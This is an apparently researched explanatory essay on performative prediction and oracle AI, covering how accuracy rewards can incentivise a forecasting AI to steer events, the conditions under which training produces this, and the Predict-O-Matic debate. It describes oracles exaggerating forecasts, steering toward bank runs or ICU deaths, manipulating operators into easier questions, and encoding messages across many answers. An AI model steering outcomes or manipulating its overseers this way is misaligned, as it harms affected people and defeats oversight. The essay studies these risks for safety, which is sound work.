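Suppose the chance of an event depends on the forecast p. If p is 50% or less, the true chance is one percentage point higher than p. If p is above 50%, the true chance is one point lower. No single forecast is exactly right, so the forecaster tosses a coin to choose between 50% and a number very slightly higher. The event happens 51% of the time after the 50% forecast and about 49% of the time after the higher one. The two errors cancel in any test that treats nearly identical forecasts nearly identically.

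The forecaster passes, but it has in effect said "50%" every time about an event that happens half the time. Its expected squared error is 0.25, the same as for someone who knows nothing and always says 50%. It could do much better by announcing 0%, which would lower the true chance to 1% and the expected squared error to 0.01. Announcing 100% would raise the true chance to 99% and give the same error.

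Perdomo proves only that such a case can exist. Few real events would follow a forecast so closely across the whole range from 0% to 100%. But the example shows why an accurate record cannot by itself rule out steering. The forecaster that always says 100% is right 99 times out of 100, so its record looks exactly like that of someone who correctly foresaw a nearly certain event. Whether or not the forecaster chose its answers for their effects, the record contains only the forecasts and the outcomes, not what would have happened after a different forecast or none.

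The missing information has to come from a comparison with cases in which nobody uses the predictions. King and Mertens note that a controlled study of this kind could expose a self-fulfilling prophecy, but that people often need to act before anyone can run one. A police force could ignore its forecasts in randomly chosen districts, but a hospital would have to continue treating patients like Hans even when doctors and families believe the treatment is futile. If an oracle publishes a forecast for a whole economy, there is no second economy, unaffected by the forecast, to compare it with.

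## Does rewarding accuracy reward steering the outcome?

An oracle that can influence an event can improve its accuracy score by forecasting the event better or, as the forum post *Underspecification of Oracle AI* warns, by using its answers to make the world more predictable.

Let f(p) be the probability of an event after an oracle announces the probability p. If the oracle has no influence, f(p) is the same for every p. A fixed point is a value of p for which f(p) = p. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) count a prediction as honest only if it is a fixed point, because the oracle is then announcing what it expects to happen after the announcement. They assume that the oracle knows f, that the people rewarding it do not, and that it picks whichever p has the highest expected score. Training may not produce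 such an oracle, but the assumptions show what the reward favours.

### Why proper scoring rules pay more for predictable events

An honest forecaster scores better on average when the event is more predictable. Under the logarithmic score, an honest forecast of 50% averages −0.693 and an honest forecast of 90% averages −0.325. The average Brier penalty falls from 0.25 to 0.09. This is harmless for rain, which the forecast doesn't affect. But if an oracle can turn an even chance into a near certainty by forecasting it, the difference in score rewards it for doing so.

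Every strictly proper rule has this feature. For any fixed forecast, the expected score plotted against the true chance of the event is a straight line, because it is a weighted average of the score if the event happens and the score if it does not. At each true chance, the honest forecast has the highest expected score, so the honest score follows the upper edge of all these lines. That edge curves upwards like the inside of a bowl, so it is highest at one or both ends. An honest forecast of at least one of the two certainties, 0% or 100%, therefore has a higher expected score than any honest forecast in between.

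Designers can tilt the bowl-shaped curve of expected honest scores by adding a bonus whenever a particular outcome occurs, but they cannot flatten it and still reward honesty. If the curve were a straight line, a forecaster could give the same answer to every question and expect to score as well as an honest one. The curvature that penalizes false reports also gives honest forecasters higher expected scores on predictable events.

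### A forecast of a fuel shortage

Suppose the earlier forecast of whether filling stations will run dry this week is for a town where the drivers' response gives f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p. These figures are made up, and the calculations based on them don't come from a published study. Solving p = 0.3 + 0.5p gives p = 0.6, so the only fixed point is 60%.

| Announced chance | True chance after the announcement | Average logarithmic score | Average Brier penalty |
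|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | −0.693 | 0.250 |
| 60% | 60% | −0.673 | 0.240 |
| 70% | 65% | −0.653 | 0.230 |
| 82% | 71% | −0.638 | 0.218 |
| 90% | 75% | −0.655 | 0.210 |
| 100% | 80% | minus infinity | 0.200 |

The logarithmic score is highest when the oracle announces an 82% chance of a shortage, which makes the true chance 71%. A shortage is then 11 points more likely than it would be under the honest forecast, and the oracle still overstates the risk by 11 points.

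The Brier penalty leads to a more extreme report. On average it is

f(p) × (1 − p)² + (1 − f(p)) × p²,

which simplifies here to 0.3 − 0.1p. Each increase in the announcement lowers the penalty, so the best report is 100%, although the true chance is then only 80%. The logarithmic score prevents this particular exaggeration, because a forecaster who has ruled out what then happens receives an infinitely bad score.

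The oracle does not stop at 60% because announcing 61% makes a shortage more likely and loses very little accuracy. For a given chance of a shortage, a small departure from the honest report barely changes the expected score. A likelier shortage benefits the oracle because, having announced about 60%, it scores −0.511 if the stations run dry and −0.916 if they do not. As the exaggeration grows, each further increase loses more accuracy. Under the logarithmic score, that loss equals the gain from making a shortage more likely when the announcement reaches 82%.

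The direction of the steering depends on whether the oracle can more easily make the event nearly certain to happen or nearly certain not to. The earlier example of an agency forecasting fuel shortages, with f(q) = 0.2 + 0.5q and a fixed point of 40%, is the mirror image of this one. Its best report under the logarithmic score is 18%, which makes the true chance 29%. That oracle would prevent some shortages by understating the danger. Residents might prefer it to the first, but it isn't rewarded for keeping them supplied with fuel. The two towns' responses to the same forecast differ by ten percentage points, which is enough to determine whether the oracle causes panic or calm.

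### How far the best report can be from the truth

A single, stable fixed point does not protect against this. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any strictly proper scoring rule, and any fixed point strictly between 0% and 100%, there is a world in which that is the only fixed point and yet another report scores higher. Their proof starts with a world in which every announcement comes exactly true. Because the score for an honest forecast is bowl-shaped as a function of the probability, some other forecast scores higher than the chosen fixed point. They then change the world slightly, so that after any other announcement the true chance ends up a little closer to the chosen fixed point than the announcement was. Only the chosen fixed point is now exactly right, but if the change is small enough, the other forecast still scores higher despite being slightly wrong.

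Such worlds are common. An honest report is the best one only if the oracle can't gain by exaggerating slightly. This requires either that its influence vanish at exactly that forecast, or that the forecast be the one where an honest report has the lowest expected score, which is 50% for the usual rules. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if f were drawn at random from a reasonably smooth distribution, the probability of either condition holding would be zero.

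They also work out how large the error can be. Write G(p) for the average score of an honest forecast of p. For two outcomes, any best report strictly between 0% and 100% satisfies

p − f(p) = f′(p) × G′(p) / G″(p).

The left side is the misreport. On the right, f′(p) is the oracle's influence, or how far the true chance moves when the announcement moves by one point. G′(p) is the slope of G, or how much the reward rises when the event becomes slightly likelier. G″(p) is the curvature of G, which determines how severely the rule penalizes a false report. Stronger influence and a steeper slope increase the misreport, and greater curvature reduces it.

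If the influence is never more than L, the announced chance can differ from the true chance by at most about 0.22 × L under the logarithmic score and 0.5 × L under the Brier score. In the first town, where L = 0.5, these limits are 11 and 25 percentage points. The oracle that announces 82% under the logarithmic score is off by 11 points, the most that score allows, and the one that announces 100% under the Brier score is off by 20. When L is below 1, an oracle's best report can differ from the fixed point by at most the limit for its score divided by 1 − L.

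The error is therefore small if the influence is small. With L = 0.1, an oracle under the logarithmic score would misstate the chance by at most about 2 percentage points. An oracle has little reason to distort a forecast that few people read. The incentive is strongest for a trusted oracle that answers questions of wide public interest.

To see how large the errors might be, Oesterheld and colleagues ran simulations with the Brier score. In one set, they generated 1,000 random linear versions of f for questions with five possible outcomes, and 948 of the runs finished within two minutes. The average distance between the best report and the true probabilities was 0.100, roughly equivalent to moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another. In a quarter of the runs, the distance was more than 0.138, equivalent to moving about ten points. They conclude that errors above 5 to 10%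 are common in this setting.

The simulated oracles had a lot of influence, though. The published averages imply a typical L of about 0.56, slightly more than in the fuel example, and nobody knows whether real forecasts come near that. The size of the error was more closely related to the location of the fixed point than to L. Errors tended to be larger when the fixed point was far from an even spread over the five outcomes, as the formula suggests, because the bowl is steeper there.

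### Can a better scoring rule keep the oracle honest?

The error depends on the ratio of slope to curvature, and for two outcomes some rules keep this ratio small everywhere. If the honest score is G(p) = e^(Kp)/K, its slope divided by its curvature is 1/K at every p, so designers can make the error as small as they like by making K large. To choose K, they need only an upper limit on the influence. With K = 50, the oracle in the first town would score best by announcing 62%, and the true chance would then be 61%.

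The rule's drawback is that the stakes vary enormously from question to question. A misreport of a given size lowers the expected score e^20 (about 485 million) times as much when the true chance is 90% as when it is 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy on probabilities near two-thirds and a few cents for accuracy on probabilities near one-half. They warn that an AI trained on such a rule might predict much worse where the stakes are low. They also prove that every proper rule with a comparable guarantee has this defect. The disparity grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks, even if the designers care only about probabilities between one-quarter and three-quarters.

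The rule also leaves the oracle with an incentive to make a shortage more likely, because its score for an honest report rises with p. The rule only deters it from misstating the risk by more than a percentage point.

With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every f with a given limit on influence. With two outcomes, a forecast can only move along a line, and designers can make the honest score curve sharply along it. With three, such as a fuel shortage, rationing and a normal week, the forecasts fill a triangle, and contour lines connect forecasts that have the same honest score. The oracle can now move its announcement along a contour. For any rule, Oesterheld and colleagues construct a world in which this move shifts the true probabilities toward a higher honest score, and the oracle gains more from that shift than it loses by misreporting.

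This result rules out a universal repair, but it does not show that the remaining error must be large. When the influence is weak, the error the proof guarantees is only about 0.013 times the influence. Designers who know more about f than its maximum slope might do better, which Oesterheld and colleagues suggest exploring in further work. But someone who knew in detail how the public would respond to every possible announcement would have less need of an oracle.

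### Scoring a report without counting its influence

The difficulty arises because the oracle compares forecasts by how well each would score in the world it would produce. Researchers on performative prediction call the forecast that scores best in this comparison performatively optimal. In the first town, it is 82% under the logarithmic score. They also call a forecast performatively stable if no other forecast would score better in the world it has produced. Under a strictly proper rule, the best forecast for a given world is the true chance in that world, so the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points.

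An oracle can reach a stable forecast by repeated correction. If it announces 90% in the first town, the true chance becomes 75%. It announces 75% the following week, and the chance becomes 67.5%. The next announcement leads to 63.75%, and the gap to 60% continues to halve. At each step the oracle only adjusts its forecast to match the latest result, without calculating what a different announcement would have caused. This procedure converges whenever the influence stays below 1. Several later proposals for safe predictors depend on this kind of training.

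Researchers disagree about which standard is better. Oesterheld and colleagues prefer stability because it leads to honest reports and does not reward choosing one fixed point over another. Perdomo considers it a weakness that stability ignores a forecast's influence. He points out that people forecast disease in order to prevent it, and argues that a good social predictor has to steer. His forecaster that always predicts 50%, for example, is very nearly stable but has almost the worst accuracy possible. However, his argument assumes that people have chosen a goal worth steering towards, whereas an oracle rewarded only for accuracy steers towards whatever is easiest to predict.

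### Does an honest forecast always exist?

An oracle can report a fixed point only if one exists. Two proofs from 1954 address whether one does. Herbert Simon's concerned election polls, which may lead voters to join the winning side or rally behind the loser. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, treated the question more generally, using a market in which suppliers respond to a published price forecast.

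Both papers rely on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. For a single probability, the theorem can be pictured with a square that has the announced chance along the bottom, the true chance up the side, and a diagonal where the two are equal. The curve of f starts on the left edge, at or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, at or below it. If the curve has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and each meeting point is a fixed point. Brouwer's theorem extends this to any number of outcomes. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) summarises the results as showing that a fixed point exists if the quantities involved stay within limits and people's responses change continuously.

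Real responses to predictions can change abruptly. For example, a government might release emergency fuel whenever the announced chance of a shortage exceeds 50%, cutting the true chance from 60% to 20%. No announcement is then correct, as in the case Perdomo constructed, because any figure above 50% makes the true chance 20% and any other figure leaves it at 60%. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in well-behaved economies a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

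Palacio-Vera's main reservation is that, to find the fixed point in Grunberg and Modigliani's market, a forecaster must know how suppliers respond to each possible forecast, including how far they believe it. A correct forecast may therefore exist that nobody can find. Palacio-Vera adds that in some settings a forecaster that did know how far people believed its forecasts could publish a false prediction while privately holding a correct one. The oracle that announces 82% and expects 71% is in this position. The 1954 theorem shows that an honest forecast is often available, but a forecaster that knows enough to find it also knows enough to benefit from a dishonest one.

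### When several forecasts would all come true

Some events have more than one fixed point. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits. A forecast of heavier traffic keeps more of them off the road, so the curve of f slopes downwards and can cross the diagonal only once. Depositors in a bank run are trackers, so their curve slopes upwards and may cross the diagonal several times. Each crossing is a different future that an honest forecast could bring about.

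Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. The chance of a run is

f(p) = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1) × (p − 0.6) × (p − 0.9),

which has fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. Depositors and the bank's staff would presumably much prefer 10%. The logarithmic score gives honest forecasts of 10% and 90% the same average, −0.325, and the Brier penalty is 0.09 for both. Neither rule distinguishes a bank that will probably survive from one that will probably fail. Both rank 60% last, and Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under any strictly proper rule a fixed point that lies between others always scores less than at least one of them.

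Once the oracle may also misreport, the tie breaks in favour of the run. Under the logarithmic score, the best report is about 97%, which makes the chance of a run about 94% and scores −0.252 on average. The best report at the safe end is between 5% and 6%, which makes the chance of a run just under 9% and scores −0.301 on average. The Brier score also favours the run. Depositors in this example respond more strongly near 90% than near 10%, so the oracle gains more by exaggerating at the high end. An oracle with no interest in banks would cause the run because the run is slightly easier to make predictable.

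A stable forecast does not necessarily lead to the better future either. A newspaper that repeatedly corrects its forecast to match events will end up at 10% if it starts at 59%, and at 90% if it starts at 61%. This is safer in one respect, since the choice between the two final forecasts no longer serves any goal, but the bank's survival then depends on an arbitrary starting forecast.

Designers could choose which outcome the oracle favors by changing the scoring rule so that an honest 10% scores higher on average than an honest 90%. They would then have to decide, for every question, which outcome is better and by how much. Armstrong expected a safe oracle to be easier to build than a safe autonomous AI largely because people could specify it without agreeing on which outcomes are better. Accuracy is a neutral standard only when a question has one correct answer, because if several answers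 would be correct, some other criterion must determine which one the oracle gives.

### How bad can a self-confirming prediction be?

In *Predicting perverse donors* (2019), Armstrong argued that even an oracle that always reports a fixed point could do great harm. He begins with a donor who has written a charity a cheque for £1,000,000. Before handing it over, the donor asks the charity to predict the amount, then replaces the cheque with one for £1 less than the prediction. The only accurate prediction is zero, so the charity gets nothing. If the donor instead adds £1 to the prediction, up to a maximum of £2,000,000, the only accurate prediction is £2,000,000.

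Neither result depends on the size of the original cheque or the size of the adjustment, which could be a penny. The fixed point depends only on how the donor reacts to predictions. If the donor could also fine the charity, the accurate prediction would be the largest possible fine. A self-confirming prediction can be arbitrarily bad in this sense, because it need not be related to what would have happened if nobody had made a prediction.

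Such extremes are likely when f(p) = a + bp and b is close to 1. The fixed point is a/(1 − b), which in the first town is 0.3/0.5, or 60%. As b approaches 1, the denominator approaches zero, so a tiny change in the background facts moves the fixed point a long way. With b = 0.95, raising a from 0.02 to 0.04 moves it from 40% to 80%. For the perverse donor, b is exactly 1, so only the limits of the donor's budget constrain the prediction.

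Armstrong accepts that the donor is implausible. Real donors have budgets and reasons, and he thinks that true self-fulfilling predictions mostly occur where events could already have gone either way. For most forecasts, b is probably far below 1 and the fixed point is close to what would have happened anyway.

He is more worried about predictions that lead people to try something new. Suppose the owner of a company that makes $100,000 a year asks a capable AI to predict next year's profit. If it predicts zero, the owner concludes that a disaster is coming and closes the company. If it predicts ten million dollars, the owner looks for a project that could earn that much and cancels everything else to fund it, and the project succeeds. Either prediction comes true, and an ordinary forecast of $100,000 might have too. In a more far-fetched version, the AI predicts a profit whose digits are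 a simple code for an instruction to build a superintelligence. The superintelligence then arranges for the company to earn exactly that amount.

The two ordinary versions require only an owner who trusts the AI and takes a surprising number seriously, as a sensible person would with a forecaster who has an excellent record. Each surprising number leads the owner to act differently, whereas the drivers' response in the fuel example changes gradually with the forecast. Such a question can have many fixed points, and they can be very far apart.

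## How could a trained predictor come to choose answers for their effects?

A scoring rule can favour an exaggerated forecast even if the oracle has never learned to make one. Oesterheld and colleagues assume an oracle that already picks the answer with the highest expected score. Whether training produces such an oracle depends largely on what its answers could change during training.

Suppose developers train a model on events that ended before they built it. Whether the model puts the chance of a fuel shortage in some past week at 60% or 82%, the outcome is the same. Its answer cannot make that week more predictable, so it can score better only by forecasting better. Treutlein and Hudson note in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* that a model trained like this may learn to report what it believes and never learn to influence outcomes, because influence brings no advantage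 on data it cannot affect.

Training only on past events is the strongest answer to the objection that rewarding accuracy also rewards steering, but it leaves two gaps. Developers may continue training after people have started to read the forecasts, and a model that learned only from the past may behave differently once it has readers.

### Past data and live forecasts

To fit a model to past data, developers do the following:

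1. Collect questions with known outcomes, along with information that was available before each event.
2. Ask the model for a probability.
3. Score it against the recorded outcome.
4. Adjust the model so that it would score better on such questions.

To train a model on live forecasts, they do this instead:

1. Ask the model for the probability of an event that has not happened yet.
2. Publish the forecast.
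3. Wait while people read it and react.
4. Score the forecast against what happened, and adjust the model.

A live forecast can affect its own outcome during the wait. Whether training rewards that influence depends on how the developers make the adjustment.

Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent. The training program calculates how a small change in each of the network's parameters would have changed the score, and adjusts the parameters to improve it. When the program applies this method directly to a scoring formula, it treats the outcome as a fixed number. It calculates how a different forecast would have scored against the same outcome, ignoring any effect that forecast would have had on the outcome. Treutlein and Hudson describe this as putting a "stop-gradient" in front of the outcome.

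In the town where the true chance of a shortage is f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, a forecast of 70% leads to a true chance of 65%. The average adjustment is therefore downwards. Under the logarithmic score it is proportional to

f(p)/p − (1 − f(p))/(1 − p),

which is zero only when f(p) = p. This learner settles at the fixed point, 60%. If the program also traced the forecast's influence on the outcome, it would add the term

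f′(p) × [ln(p) − ln(1 − p)].

At 60% this extra term is 0.5 × ln(1.5), or about 0.2, so the forecast would keep rising.

A program can include that influence without anyone writing down the extra term, by trying different forecasts and making the ones that scored well more likely. Suppose the model announces 60% in some weeks and 70% in others. The average scores are −0.673 and −0.653, so the program shifts towards 70%, and eventually towards 82%. Treutlein and Hudson give two standard methods that would do this on live outcomes. Policy gradients raise the probability of outputs that earned high rewards, and Q-learning estimates the average reward for each possible output so that the system can choose the output with the highest estimate.

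The reward for steering is small compared with the random variation in the program's weekly score. In this example, the program would need about 2,000 weeks at each forecast before the difference in average score was twice its standard error. One town could not supply that much data, but a system that published forecasts for thousands of similar towns could collect it within weeks.

### Hudson's four routes

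Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, lists four ways in which a predictor could come to steer even if its developers never intentionally trained it on the effects of its answers:

- The model searches over possible answers and chooses by expected score.
- Something other than gradient descent selects between models.
- A model trained only on historical data generalises to a setting where it can influence the outcome.
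- Developers build powerful models by a process that doesn't use gradients.

The last is the simplest. A program could keep a table of the average score for each possible announcement and always make the one with the highest average. An evolutionary algorithm could make random changes to many forecasting programs and copy the most successful. Both would favour the exaggerated fuel forecast if they learned from live results, even though neither would calculate a gradient.

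Avoiding gradient-free methods would not be enough to prevent steering, because policy gradients also reward it when the predictor is trained on live outcomes. An update rewards steering if it gives the forecast credit for whatever followed instead of treating the outcome as fixed.

### Searching for the answer with the best score

Developers might deliberately build search into a model, since considering several answers often improves the final one. A network might also learn to search because searching helped it during training. Such a model becomes an agent if it predicts the outcome of each possible answer and then picks the answer with the best expected score.

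Hudson gives the example of an intensive care unit that provides extra care to patients whose predicted chance of death is above 70%. Patients of one type have a 90% chance of dying without this care and a 20% chance with it. No forecast for them is a fixed point, because a forecast of 90% leads to extra care, which lowers the chance to 20%, while a forecast of 20% leads to no extra care, which leaves the chance at 90%.

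Gradient descent that treats outcomes as fixed makes the forecast move back and forth across the threshold. With small adjustments, the upward and downward moves balance when about 29% of these patients receive extra care, and about 70% of them die. A model that searches for the best score forecasts exactly 70%, because this is the highest forecast at which the unit withholds the care, and so the closest to the 90% death rate that results. Treating everyone would have kept the death rate at 20%, so neither model serves the patients well, but the one that optimises its score causes more deaths.

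To steer the outcome, the search model needs only an estimate of how the staff will respond and a rule for comparing scores. If the search kept the expected outcome fixed while comparing answers, it would have no incentive to steer.

### Competition between models

Developers often train several versions of a model and keep the best. In population-based training, they do this repeatedly, copying the successful versions and discarding the others. Customers can have the same effect when they stop using forecasting services that have poor records. Even if each version learned by a method that treats outcomes as fixed, choosing between versions by their live results can reward them for influencing those outcomes.

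Suppose ten versions each publish forecasts for a different town, and all the towns react like the first one. A version that happens to exaggerate and announce 82% scores −0.638 on average, while one that honestly announces 60% scores −0.673. The developers keep the version that exaggerates because it appears to be the better forecaster. Treutlein and Hudson describe a similar risk when developers choose a learning algorithm's settings by their total score over a period of live forecasting. David Krueger and colleagues ran experiments on this kind of selection.

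Competition has a different effect when all the forecasters predict the same event. If one publishes 82% and this makes the true chance 71%, a rival can submit 71% and get an average score of −0.602. The rival gains more from the exaggeration than the forecaster who exaggerated. Hudson's proposal for safer predictors uses this effect.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove a related result for prediction markets, which combine the forecasts of many traders. If each trader has only a small weight, the market's equilibrium forecast is close to a fixed point, because no trader can gain much by moving the forecast. Competition between a few dominant forecasters with separate audiences is therefore more dangerous than competition between many small ones predicting the same thing.

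### One training record, several possible policies

Training only on past data neither rewards nor penalizes a model for choosing answers for their effects. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Hudson and Treutlein point out that several policies would fit the same historical record equally well. These policies produce different forecasts only when the forecasts have effects.

| Policy that fits the past data | What it may do once people read the forecasts |
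|---|---|
| Report the estimated probability of each outcome | Report a fixed point, with no preference for one over another |
| Maximise the expected score | Exaggerate, or choose the most predictable future |
| Predict a world in which nobody sees the forecast | Give a forecast that its own publication makes wrong |
| Maximise the score as it stands after the event | Use any later opportunity to make an old forecast come true |
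| Maximise the total score over all questions | Give a worse answer now in return for easier questions later |

More tests on past questions cannot distinguish these policies, because the policies would all give the same answers to those questions. A model could pass every such test and still exaggerate as soon as it is used in public.

The post also gives a reason to expect honest reporting. A model that maximises its score has to estimate the probabilities and then calculate which report would score best. On historical data under a proper scoring rule, the best report is always the honest estimate, so the second step adds nothing. If training favours simpler models, it should favour one that skips that step and reports its estimate. Such a model would still have no preference between a fixed point of 80% and one of 30%, whereas a model that maximises its expected score would choose 80%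 because it makes the outcome more predictable.

This is a plausible argument about which policy training is more likely to find, but not a guarantee. Developers may have trained the same network on other tasks, such as winning games or completing work for users, where training rewarded choosing outputs for their effects. The network would then already be able to do the extra calculation. Hudson and Treutlein think that an oracle that takes no account of the consequences of its predictions is unlikely to arise by default, and they did not know how to make training more likely to produce one.

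A very capable model could also work out that people react to its forecasts, even if its training data contained no examples of this. That knowledge alone would not make the model choose forecasts for their effects, since an honest forecaster also needs it to find a fixed point, which is a forecast that remains accurate after people react to it.

### The Predict-O-Matic debate

Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) brought many of these questions together. In the story, a machine answers the public's questions about the future, and the people building it disagree about whether it will produce self-fulfilling prophecies. They intend it only to minimise its prediction error, but once everyone relies on it, they can no longer treat it as a passive observer.

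John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, replied that such a machine need not treat itself as special. A learning algorithm can look for patterns in data about itself as it would in any other data. Its model of the world may include an object called the Predict-O-Matic that is often right, without identifying that object as the machine making the forecast. He called this "dualist", after the philosophical view that the mind is separate from the physical world.

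He compared the machine with a stock analyst who expects a company's shares to stay overvalued for the next month. Before publishing this forecast, the analyst realises that investors would react by selling the shares, which would make it wrong. The analyst drops it and looks for a forecast that would still be true after publication. This search for a fixed point requires running the predictor again with its own forecast added to the data, but a plain predictor just produces a forecast from data and nobody runs it again.

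One commenter doubted that the separation would last. A network that has to model itself to predict well would be simpler if it used the same machinery to make forecasts and to predict its own forecasts, and training tends to favour simple models. John_Maxwell answered that a network could use similar machinery for both without recognising itself. Someone who keeps seeing staplers around an office may expect them all to work the same way without concluding that they are one stapler.

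Another commenter argued that if the machine made forecasts in the real world and learned from what followed, training would favour versions that took their own influence into account. John_Maxwell agreed that this sounded like reinforcement learning, but said he had a different design in mind. The commenter accepted that a model trained on fixed data and then left unchanged probably wouldn't behave this way. John_Maxwell's reply is convincing for that kind of model, but it doesn't cover one that learns by trial and error from its published forecasts.

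His follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, weakened the reply further. Suppose a predictor composes a story about the future and revises it until every part is plausible. The story includes a second predictor, which is nearly always right, and an important person who will act on its forecast. A version in which the second predictor is wrong seems implausible, so the first predictor changes that forecast to match the events. The person then acts differently, so the events have to change too. The revisions may stop only at a fixed point, even though the first predictor has no concept of itself.

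People can produce a similar result by using a predictor repeatedly. In the comments on John_Maxwell's post, Demski gives the example of a person who often asks the predictor what they are going to do and tends to follow its answer. Their behaviour becomes a little more regular, the predictor learns the new pattern, and its next answers reinforce it. This process approaches a fixed point even though neither the person nor the predictor was searching for one.

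Another comment described a learner that assumes its forecasts have no effect. When it predicts A, A happens 99% of the time, and when it predicts B, B always happens. If it predicts B in half of the rounds, B happens in 50.5% of all rounds. The learner then raises its estimate of how likely B is, predicts B more often and, in the long run, always predicts B.

This drift could be extremely slow. If the learner based each new estimate only on its latest large batch of results, the remaining gap would halve in about 69 batches. If it weighted its entire history equally, halving the gap would take, on average, about 2^100 times as many rounds as it had already played. In either case, the learner isn't choosing B for its effects, so this is not manipulation, but it shows that self-fulfilling prophecies can persist after the incentive to steer is removed.

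### How developers train forecasting models now

Most published work in 2025 and 2026 trains language models on questions that have already been resolved. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, withheld information dated after the forecast and used proper scoring rules as the reward. Their training improved the Brier score of Qwen3-32B, an open model, by 27% and halved its calibration error.

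In *Do Your Own Research* (2026), Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues also trained a model to gather its own evidence. They used more than 2,100 resolved questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, and filtered the model's web searches to exclude anything published after each question's cutoff. The reward was the Brier score. *AlphaBet* (2026) likewise trains forecasting agents on the outcomes of dated events, using research tools that restrict them to earlier information.

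Afifi and colleagues trained their model with GRPO, a form of policy gradient. Using this type of method on live, published forecasts could reward steering, but the outcomes in their training data were already fixed. The data, rather than the learning algorithm, puts their model on the safe side of the comparison.

*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains models on live questions. At 20:00 each day, the system takes a batch of questions due to be resolved the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will fall within a certain range. The model must search the web at least once before it gives a probability. At 20:30 the next day, the system looks up the outcomes, calculates the rewards and uses them to update the model by reinforcement learning. Three open models improved over successive rounds.

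Live training, in which forecasts are scored once the outcomes are known, can create an incentive to steer an outcome only if the forecast can affect it. If the system stores its forecasts until the results arrive, and nobody sees or acts on them before then, the outcomes are as independent of the model as historical ones. Some outcomes, such as temperatures in Dallas, would be independent of the forecasts even if everyone read them.

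The incentive could appear if a company ran the same daily loop while publishing its forecasts or trading on them. The way GRPO computes rewards might limit the effect. It generates several answers to the same question and compares their scores. If all the answers are scored against the same outcome, a forecast that makes the event more predictable raises the other answers' scores too. Much of the reward for steering should therefore cancel out, as it does for competing forecasters in one town. This is an inference from the method, not an experimental finding, and it wouldn't apply if developers then chose between whole models by their public track records.

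Retraining on newer historical data can also feed a forecaster's effects back into its training, because outcomes recorded after people began using it partly reflect its forecasts. Fitting the next version to those outcomes repeats the correction that moved the fuel forecast from 90% towards 60%, which doesn't reward steering. But if the developers also keep whichever version scored best in use, that selection does reward steering.

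None of these studies reports a deployed forecaster that steered events to improve its score. Exaggerated forecasts alone would not be evidence of steering, since they can result from ordinary flaws in training. *AlphaBet* cites Bereket and Leskovec, who found that the step in GRPO that rescales rewards by how much they vary within a group of answers can make a model overconfident about uncertain yes-or-no events. A model with this flaw might forecast 82% when the true chance is 71%, as the steering oracle did, even if nobody read its forecasts.

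## Can an oracle influence the questions it is asked later?

An oracle that cannot affect the event it is forecasting may still be able to affect which question it is asked next. A short explainer, *Why can't we just build an "oracle AI"*, warns that an oracle might manipulate its operators into asking it easier questions.

An answer can affect later questions in three ways. First, it can change what users want to know. If a city's health department asks an oracle why hospital admissions have risen, and the oracle attributes the rise to flu, the department's next questions will be about flu. Second, the answer may change the world they ask about. If the department closes the schools, a question about next week's admissions will have a different correct answer. Third, the answer may enter the data on which developers train a later model. If doctors who have read it record doubtful cases as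 flu, a model trained on the hospital's records will learn partly from the oracle's answer.

The first two effects can raise the later scores of the oracle that gave the answer. The third helps only a later model, so it can reward influence only if developers train or choose models in a way that links one version's success to the next. All three are in addition to the reward for steering the outcome of a single question.

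### When easier questions outweigh a worse answer

Suppose the oracle's best explanation for the admissions is flu combined with an unfamiliar infection. If it gives this full answer, there is an 80% chance that experts will mark it right, and the department will follow up with nine hard questions about the infection. The oracle has a 60% chance of getting each one right. If it mentions only flu, there is a 50% chance that experts will mark it right, and the department will ask nine easy questions. The oracle has a 95% chance of getting each of those right. These figures are invented, and the arithmetic does not come from a published study.

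| Answer | Expected score on the first question | Expected score on the next nine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.80 | 9 × 0.60 = 5.40 | 6.20 |
| Flu only | 0.50 | 9 × 0.95 = 8.55 | 9.05 |

The full answer scores higher if only the first question counts (0.8 to 0.5), but the slanted answer scores higher over all ten questions (9.05 to 6.2).

Training programs often give later rewards less weight. If each later question counts for a fraction g of the first, the full answer scores 0.8 + 5.4g and the slanted one 0.5 + 8.55g, so the slanted answer scores higher when g is above about 0.095. With 99 follow-up questions instead of nine, the threshold falls below 0.01. Many programs instead give each reward a fixed fraction of the previous reward's weight. With nine follow-ups, the slanted answer then scores higher when that fraction exceeds about 0.46, and designers usually set it much closer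 to 1 for programs meant to plan ahead.

A proper scoring rule would not remove this advantage, because even an oracle that answers every question honestly scores better on predictable ones. It can gain by answering the first question dishonestly if that leads to more predictable questions later.

The department could protect itself against the first effect by fixing its list of questions in advance, but an answer could still change the world. If the town with the fuel shortages asks for a forecast every Monday, and one alarming forecast leads the council to ration fuel permanently, the questions on later Mondays may be easier to answer. A fixed list also prevents people from following up on what they have just learned, which is much of the reason for consulting an oracle.

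### What episodic reward requires

The usual remedy is an episodic reward, which depends only on the current question, so g is zero. The developers grade one answer, adjust the model for that answer alone, and repeat this for the next question. The slanted answer then lowers the oracle's reward by 0.3 points, with no later gain to offset the loss.

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) consider it crucial that each reward depend on only one question, even if the oracle can only choose from a short list of permitted answers. If its reward covered many questions, the oracle might give a series of answers that are each safe but dangerous in combination. For example, twenty yes-or-no answers can encode any one of 1,048,576 messages, although each answer conveys little information.

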